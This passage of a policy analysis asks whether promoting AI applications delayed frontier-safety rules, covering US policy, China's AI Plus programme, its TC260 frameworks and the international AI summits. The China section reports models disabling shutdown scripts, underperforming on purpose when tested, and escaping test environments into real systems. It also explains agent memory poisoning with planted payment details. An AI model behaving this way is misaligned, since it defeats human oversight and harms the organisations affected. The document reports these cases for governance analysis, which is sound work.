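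| October to December 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Cyber and biological risks, control of models | Incident reports, deadline for auditors |

The timeline gives little support to the claim that flagship narratives delayed frontier oversight. The federal government had no formal scheme for reviewing powerful models for about 16 months, from January 2025 to June 2026. Trump created that gap before he launched any showcase, so the showcases cannot have caused it. They might have prolonged it, but it ended six months after the launch of Genesis, when promotion of AI for science was at its height. Biden had also promoted many of the same uses, and he still required reports. The difference in January 2025 was a new president with a different view of regulation.

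The reported objection to a 90-day review was that it would hurt competitiveness. Opponents could have warned that it would keep new treatments from patients, which sounds better than protecting companies. Officials' stated reasons are imperfect evidence of their motives, but it is informative that they did not make this argument.

Rivalry and industry preferences explain the voluntary form more easily than a showcase project does. The June order's ban on compulsory licences repeats the administration's position since January 2025, and Sacks and the companies preferred the same thing. Genesis, the government's scientific flagship, can at most have reinforced the choice, because Trump had rejected compulsory rules ten months before Genesis began. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations to work on the project, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia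 and xAI, all five of which later signed the accord. Needing these companies gives the government a reason not to antagonise them, much as British officials worry about losing early access to models.

The emphasis on cyber risk has a simpler cause. Mythos caused alarm because it could hack, and the agencies that responded were the ones responsible for defending computers. The theory of focusing events predicts that policy responses will target whatever has just frightened people. When models themselves broke into other organisations' systems during the summer, a clause on such break-ins was added to the accord.

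Biology is the only subject where flagship applications may have influenced the kind of oversight. Biden's reporting threshold applied to biological models, whereas the Action Plan put its main controls on synthetic DNA and the June order's tests covered only hacking. A government that hopes for AI-designed drugs has a good reason to control DNA orders instead of models, because screening customers is a small burden on drug companies and removing biological knowledge from models could be a large one. No official gave that reason, and DNA screening is sensible anyway because a design is harmless until someone makes it. The accord and the Force's report have since brought biological risk back into the review of models.

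## China: the AI Plus programme and rules on content, misuse and frontier risk

China's government has set targets for AI adoption, whereas American presidents have praised AI's uses in medicine and science without saying how much of it the country should adopt. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "opinion", a policy document that directs ministries and local governments, on an initiative called AI Plus. The opinion, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), calls for smart devices and AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. If promoting AI's benefits weakens the rules on its dangers, the effect should be easy to see in China, where officials have adoption targets to meet.

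### Adoption by target

AI Plus covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. They include most of the usual flagship applications. The State Council wants AI to speed up major scientific discoveries, provide virtual teachers and "smart learning partners" in schools, give everyone a good health assistant, and improve monitoring of air, water and soil. It uses more cautious language for hospitals than for factories, calling for AI-assisted diagnosis to spread "in an orderly fashion" but for industry to accelerate. The governance field also includes uses that critics elsewhere would call application risks, such as AI for public security and for identifying information online.

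The headline targets are vague. The State Council did not say whether its 70% target refers to people, households or companies, and phones or cars with AI features may count along with agents. Plans for individual sectors are more specific. For example, CSET's translation of *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* includes a goal of 1,000 benchmark enterprises, but its promise of better safety governance has no numerical target. Officials have to show "tangible results", and factories are easier to count than prevented accidents.

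The opinion's short passage on safety lists opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and biased algorithms, and calls for systems of monitoring, warning and emergency response. As the crowding-out argument would predict, it mentions neither weapons nor loss of control. But twenty days after the opinion became public, a state standards committee published guidance covering both.

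### Rules on what people see

China has regulated AI one subject at a time, mostly through the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

| Subject | In force from | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | What news feeds spread, addiction, unfair pricing, treatment of delivery workers |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | False news, impersonation |
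| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Political content, discrimination, privacy, reliability |
| Labels on AI-made content | September 2025 | Deception by unmarked text, images and sound |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | AI risks in general |
| Human-like chatbots | July 2026 | Emotional dependence, harm to children |

Several of these rules address application risk, such as unfair prices, and others address misuse, but none is mainly about frontier risk. Providers of synthetic-media tools must verify users' identities and tell them to get consent before editing another person's face or voice, which should hinder voice-cloning fraud. The labelling rules require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's data, and Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026) lists the accompanying technical standard as mandatory.

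Political content doesn't fit any of the three categories well, since few other governments would list a chatbot that criticises the ruling party among the risks of AI. Yet it largely determines which AI providers must comply. As Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, providers of generative AI with "public opinion or social mobilization capabilities" must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They must also show that the models uphold core socialist values. The earlier rules on recommendation algorithms use the same test of public influence.

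The generative AI rules apply only to services offered to the public. A program that marks tumours on scans for a hospital's own doctors is therefore left to the medical device regulator. A model that a laboratory uses only for its own research is also outside the rules, much as it is in the EU. A public chatbot has to pass the assessment in practice, even if its maker advertises it as a tutor.

The assessment follows a national standard that lists 31 risks, from content and discrimination to commercial fairness and individual rights. A 2024 version required developers to ask their model at least 300 questions that it ought to refuse, and the model passed if it refused at least 95% of them. Regulators also wanted chatbots to discuss politics in the approved way, so developers had to ask another 300 questions that the model ought to answer, some of them about China's political system and history.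 It could refuse no more than 5% of these.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe the Communist Party's focus on information content as "unwavering". This focus explains China's choice of regulated systems better than any flagship application does, because the rules cover products that influence public opinion, whether or not they are part of AI Plus. Timing is weaker evidence, because although the first three sets of rules came into force at least two years before AI Plus, China had been promoting AI in medicine and education since its 2017 plan.

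In October 2025, the National People's Congress Standing Committee, which passes most of China's laws, added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and oversight. It gives developers no specific new duties, so it deserves less weight than its place in a statute suggests. Concordia AI, a social enterprise, treats the article as a signal of continued policy attention in its newsletter, AI Safety in China.

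### Companionship, promoted and then restricted

China promotes companion chatbots through AI Plus but also regulates their risks. The State Council wanted developers to build companionship applications and praised AI's role in "providing emotional comfort". Four months later, the CAC published draft rules on human-like chatbots. The draft would have required chatbots to remind users after two hours of continuous use, and a human to take over if a user threatened suicide. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of AI Safety in China, the agencies softened the rules overall but strengthened protections for children.

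Promoting companion chatbots clearly did not prevent their regulation. American states passed laws on the same product in the same months without any programme to promote it, so harm to children is a likelier cause of the rules than AI Plus. It is less clear why China softened its draft. The change might reflect the State Council's enthusiasm, objections from companies, or ordinary corrections to a draft that was too broad.

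### The safety framework, from 2024 to 2026

China's fullest official treatment of misuse and frontier risk is in non-binding guidance. In September 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), and it has revised it every September since. Zhang and colleagues note that the framework covers the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons as well as loss of human control. A Chinese standards body was therefore addressing frontier risk eleven months before AI Plus.

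Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. It also introduced risk grades based on an application's setting, its scale and the system's level of intelligence. Sheehan and Singer read it as a sign of growing concern about the abuse of open-source models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Alibaba and Huawei, which would have to follow any stricter rules, helped write the guidance.

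TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, is much more specific about models that misbehave. It describes reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, and broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may be unable to foresee or control its speed and direction.

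TC260 gives agents their own risk category and a separate annex. It divides their weaknesses into four groups: excessive permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. For example, if someone plants false bank details for a supplier in the memory of an agent that pays a company's bills, every later payment to that supplier could go to a thief, even though the model works as designed. TC260 also considers cyberattacks, both by criminals who give AI orders in plain language and by agents that attack a system on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate goal.

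TC260 calls the innovative development of AI the first priority and recommends regulatory sandboxes that tolerate mistakes. It counts other countries' export controls as a supply-chain safety risk, adding a concern about the AI race to a list of technical hazards. For catastrophic risk, it proposes studying guidelines that countries could agree on.

The framework is not a compulsory law, but regulators can measure companies against it, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in a state television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). This gives it more force than a voluntary code would have, because the same regulators decide whether a public chatbot may launch. But measuring companies depends on testing, and Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said that routine professional testing was still missing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source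 components and the strength of safety guardrails (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)).

Promoting open models conflicts with preventing their misuse. The State Council wants a thriving open-source ecosystem and suggests that universities give students credit for contributing to it. TC260 acknowledges that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy. Version 3.0 therefore prohibits certain conduct by people who download and use such models, but criminals will ignore these prohibitions.

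Developers can do more before release. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that the Chinese developer of the Kimi models had taken steps to curb cyber offence. The conflict between promoting open models and limiting their misuse supports a version of the crowding-out argument, but with a different cause. China promotes open models to build an industry and win users abroad, and does not need them to advertise cancer screening.

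### Why there is no general AI law

In its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, the State Council said it was preparing to submit a draft AI law to the Standing Committee. The 2025 plan, published that May, no longer mentioned the draft and instead promised to advance legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. The AI Plus opinion repeated the phrase in August. This wording leaves open whether the result will be one law, several, or amendments such as the one to the Cybersecurity Law.

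Officials have explained little about the change, but their reasons for relying on guidance are indirect evidence of why it happened. Li Yangchun, of a research academy that helped to draft version 3.0, told state media that China's governance has to be agile so that its framework can change with the technology. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a government that has grown more cautious about binding rules, while the CAC uses TC260's annual updates to keep its influence. A statute that takes years to pass would not suit that approach. International competition may also have mattered. The plan changed four months after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention and President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, but the timing is the only evidence of a connection.

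Scholars have continued to draft proposals for a comprehensive AI law. AI Safety in China reported in 2025 that one group had added whistleblower protection and wider ethics reviews to its proposal. Legal scholars have since raised extreme risks in their proposals. A team at Nanjing University prefers a short "basic law" that would state principles and leave the details to later regulations. Expert drafts were still under discussion in October 2026, according to Concordia AI, and China had no general AI law at the start of December.

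### Research on frontier policies and shared concerns

Zhang and colleagues ask what China would need to do to act on its concern about catastrophe. They compared Chinese regulations, standards and company pledges with the EU's code of practice and the frontier laws of California and New York. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The country's emergency system covers prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. TC260 applied these four phases to generative AI in guidelines that sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity.

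The researchers propose to strengthen the first two phases by requiring developers to keep frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test for, sets a threshold for each, and commits in advance to what it will do if a model crosses one. It might decide, for example, that a model able to guide a beginner through culturing a dangerous virus must have specified safeguards before public release. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a template for these policies in July 2025, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

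Other companies have promised less. Seventeen, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that cover testing before release. DeepSeek did not sign the July 2025 update, which put more emphasis on the misuse of frontier AI. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed commitments at the Seoul summit had fulfilled them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current Chinese measures mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophic risks. They describe China's emergency preparedness mechanisms as underdeveloped, but argue that regulators could extend existing assessments and monitoring to more severe threats.

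*Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), by Saad Siddiqui, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, found strong or moderate overlap between American and Chinese documents on algorithmic transparency, system reliability and the need to involve many kinds of participants. The study analysed more than 40 policy and corporate governance documents in their original languages, comparing the risks each side perceived and the ways it proposed to govern them. It used an adapted version of the categories from AGORA, the archive used for the count of American federal documents.

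Transparency and reliability matter for every kind of AI, but they are easiest to apply to ordinary products. Governments can also use these terms to mean different things. A Chinese regulator may want to inspect a news feed's algorithm to control what it promotes, while an American regulator may want to check that it doesn't discriminate. Because the study covers about 40 documents, many chosen for their prominence, it is more useful for suggesting topics for diplomats than for measuring how much attention either government pays to a risk. The documents also predate version 3.0 and the American accord of September 2026, which both cover models that break into other systems.

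### Whether the targets delay frontier rules

China removed the AI law from its legislative plan three months before AI Plus appeared, so the programme's targets did not cause the removal, although a desire for growth may explain both decisions. Binding rules continued to come into force afterwards. Four sets took effect in the three and a half years to September 2025, and the chatbot rules followed ten months later. None of these rules was about frontier risk.

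The 2027 target of 70% adoption includes AI agents. A year after the government set it, its standards committee made agents the main addition to its list of dangers. Requiring a person's approval for every payment or deleted file would make agents safer but less convenient, so ministries trying to meet the target have a reason to prefer guidance. The case for delaying binding rules is therefore stronger for agents than for other applications. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), a summary of a news agency report, describes the government turning its principles into concrete rules for agents so that users keep the power to decide. If those rules require approval only for trivial actions, or arrive after the target date, it will be hard to dismiss the suspicion that the government put adoption first.

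Central control lets China promote and restrict the same technology quickly, as it did with companion chatbots. At a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and all three appear in the AI Plus opinion. China already has a compulsory assessment before release, which the US Congress is still debating. Regulators could add questions about pathogens or self-replication to this assessment without waiting for a general AI law. They have had this power for more than three years, so the main obstacle is probably their priorities rather than their capacity.

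Chinese experts have stated those priorities openly. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report written mainly by people from Chinese institutions, ranks misuse, information integrity and critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It recommends "forward-looking assessment" of catastrophic risks because their possible triggers are still poorly understood. But it also recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment wherever the consequences might be hard to reverse. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable.

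These judgements are enough to explain the lack of binding frontier rules, whatever the influence of showcase applications. They may also be changing. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. The gap between stated priorities and compulsory requirements is now larger than it was in 2024, because official guidance states that AI must always remain under human control, while the compulsory assessment still concentrates on the content chatbots give the public.

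## The international AI summits: from frontier safety to applications

China also signed the joint declarations of three of the four international AI summits held between November 2023 and February 2026. The first summit was about the dangers of frontier models, and the fourth was mostly about how countries could adopt AI. People who think that showcases push safety aside can cite the series as an obvious example. The declarations are not binding, but many of the same governments negotiated them, so a change in wording is a fair sign of a change in what those governments wanted to discuss.

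### Four meetings

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park to agree on next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023). All 28 countries present and the EU signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It names public services such as health and education, along with food security, clean energy and climate, as fields in which AI could do good, and bias, privacy and deceptive content as problems. But its agenda for action concerns frontier models, which the signatories thought could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

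On the second day a smaller group, which did not include China, discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, which produced a short declaration by leaders and a longer statement by ministers. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces both. The ministers promoted AI in welfare, education, healthcare, manufacturing and finance. They also described frontier risks in more detail than the Bletchley signatories had, including models that help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. Brazil, China and Ireland, which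 had signed at Bletchley, are not among the 27 countries listed in the ministers' statement.

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the most demanding company pledges of the series. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. By the end of 2025, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had found published frameworks from 12 companies.

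France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* announced a week of demonstrations and 50 showcase projects linked to the UN's development goals. The risks in the final statement were mainly digital divides, market concentration, AI's energy use and threats to reliable information. The main company initiative was a coalition for sustainable AI, launched alongside an observatory of AI's energy use led by the International Energy Agency. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed the statement, including China, but the United States and Britain did not. Washington gave no immediate reason. A British spokesperson told Reuters that the country would only sign what was in its national interest, and the British government also complained that the statement did not deal adequately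 with national security.

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's declaration promotes access to computing resources, AI for science, skills training and a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy. It raises concerns about security and AI's demands on energy and natural resources. The declaration was endorsed by 89 countries and organisations, including China, Russia, the United States and Britain (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*).

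In New Delhi, several frontier developers and Indian firms made modest promises to share anonymised findings on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. India's technology minister focused more on investment and claimed over $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026).

### A count of words

The table below shows how often certain words occur in each text, excluding titles and lists of signatories. The Bletchley signatories used "frontier", "catastrophic" and "misuse" to describe the dangers that had brought them together. The table also includes "severe" because the Seoul ministers used it for the same kind of harm, and their statement would look much milder without it. The remaining words stand for the usual flagship applications. The counts include variants such as "healthcare" and "sustainability".

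| Words | Bletchley | Seoul, leaders | Seoul, ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 8 | 2 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic, severe | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Misuse | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **All risk words** | **11** | **2** | **23** | **0** | **0** |
| Health | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Education | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Climate, sustainable | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| **All flagship words** | **8** | **3** | **10** | **7** | **1** |

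The Paris figures are based on the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, which spells out "Sustainable Development Goals". The count is one lower in versions that abbreviate the phrase.

The risk words disappear from the declarations after Seoul, as people who believe in displacement would expect, but the flagship words do not increase. Health, the leading showcase in most countries, disappears at the same time as frontier risk, and the New Delhi declaration contains only one flagship word. That declaration is about adoption in general. It contains "access" seven times and "voluntary" ten times, but never "risk" or "safety". The texts replaced frontier safety with a general programme for spreading AI and gave little detail about what the AI would be for.

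Word counts are a crude measure, but correcting for their flaws would not change the finding that the last two texts leave out frontier risk. The climate words miss the New Delhi text's references to energy-efficient AI, and its phrase "secure, trustworthy and robust" might include some frontier risks. The Bletchley text lists health and education as areas where people already use AI, then warns of risks there, so not every flagship word promotes an application. Most uses of "sustainable" in the Paris text concern AI's own footprint or economic growth rather than climate modelling.

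### The case that applications displaced safety

The best evidence for displacement is that governments left their work on risk thresholds unfinished. In Seoul, ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds. It commends the earlier summits' safety work and notes the companies' voluntary commitments, but adds nothing to either.

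Dario Amodei of Anthropic criticized the Paris summit at the time as a "missed opportunity", and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also thought leaders had failed to take the risks seriously enough. Vice President Vance welcomed the change, telling the summit he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety.

The change in focus began before President Trump returned to office. The Seoul declaration of May 2024 already refers to the French meeting as the "AI Action Summit", so France had chosen a broader theme months before the American election. Trump took office shortly before the Paris summit, which may still have affected what France could get others to sign. The United States and Britain rejected the Paris statement and then endorsed the New Delhi one, which committed its signatories to less and avoided the words "risk" and "safety". A text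 that China, Russia, Iran and the United States can all accept will probably leave out whatever divides them, including frontier rules.

### What the hosts and lower-income countries reply

Hosts argue that the early summits neglected most of the world. Only three African countries signed at Bletchley, compared with 12 at New Delhi. The French organisers consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations, and reported that people around the world wanted a say in the design of AI rather than to be "passive consumers" of it. A country with no frontier developer and few data centres is largely discussing other people's decisions at a summit on frontier models, whereas access to computing power and tools in local languages affects what its own hospitals and schools can do.

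Lower-income countries also have a safety argument for access. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said that high-income countries have 500 cyber incident response teams and low-income countries have six. If criminals used a frontier model to shut down a hospital network in a low-income country, there might be no team to respond. Many of these countries also can't test the foreign models they depend on. Computing power and trained staff would help with both problems.

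This is a good argument for discussing access at the summits, but it does not explain why the declarations had to drop frontier risk. The UN and Barbados discussed both at a one-day meeting in Bridgetown in November 2026. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and reported support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI processors (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

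### Where frontier safety went

The other reply is that safety work continued but moved to specialists. Two bodies that grew out of the early summits do much of it.

The International AI Safety Report has remained a regular forum for frontier risk. At Bletchley, governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of that risk, and Bengio led an expert assessment to provide it. He and his colleagues published an interim version in time for Seoul, a full report in January 2025 just before Paris, and a second in February 2026 just before New Delhi. The reports cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in more depth than any summit declaration. But the experts assess evidence and do not recommend policies, and no government has to respond to them. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the report.

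The other is the network of testing institutes that leaders agreed in Seoul to develop. Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. They compare methods and run joint tests so that institutes in Japan or Kenya can interpret a result from Britain. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

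These bodies kept the technical work going, but they could not bring heads of government and company leaders together and get promises with deadlines, as the summits did in 2023 and 2024. No later summit in the series got companies to make a new promise on catastrophic risk.

Governments and companies made such promises again in the autumn of 2026, but at other meetings. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Norway and Finland led the call, which 32 states had signed by 20 November. On 9 November, President Macron hosted a gathering whose declaration focuses on dangerous misuse and loss of control. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026)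 names six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, as its first signatories. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their tests in a standard format. The United States, Britain, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories.

Two weeks later in Bridgetown, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Gill had already said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

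The return of frontier risk is hard to reconcile with the displacement argument, because the flagship narrative did not weaken first. Guterres planned to open the Bridgetown meeting with AI's promise for health systems, education and hurricane forecasting. The Paris signatories in November also praised AI as a driver of economic, scientific and social progress before they turned to weapons and loss of control. The changes since New Delhi were the alarm over Mythos, the summer's escapes from test environments and the warnings of September. This fits the theory of focusing events much better. The summit series was poorly suited to reacting to such events because it picks its theme long in advance.

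### Whether the hosts changed their own laws

If summit themes shaped regulation, hosts would have legislated on their chosen themes. Britain, which chose frontier safety, still has no law on frontier models. South Korea comes closest to the expected pattern. Its legislature passed a general AI law in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, that includes safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computation. But Korean legislators had already been working on AI bills for several years, and the law also promotes the industry.

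Frontier rules in France did not weaken after it changed the summit's theme. The EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect six months after the Paris summit, and France had opposed such duties in 2023, before it hosted the summit. India had also settled its approach before its own summit, with guidelines in November 2025 that relied on existing laws instead of a new AI statute. India said little about misuse at the summit, but it brought in compulsory labels for AI-made content and much shorter deadlines for removing unlawful material on 20 February 2026, the day after participants adopted a declaration that stressed voluntary measures.

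The order of events suggests that hosts choose summit themes to suit their existing policies. A theme therefore helps show what the host wants to be known for, but it is only weak evidence of what the host will regulate.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the title "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives it two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, also wants to emphasise participation by developing countries (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

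The Swiss government set these priorities in August 2026, before the autumn's calls for frontier testing, and deliberately left room for later developments. Geneva will be the first summit in the series since frontier risk returned to the diplomatic agenda. The thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul are still missing, but the governments that signed in Paris in November have promised work that could produce them.
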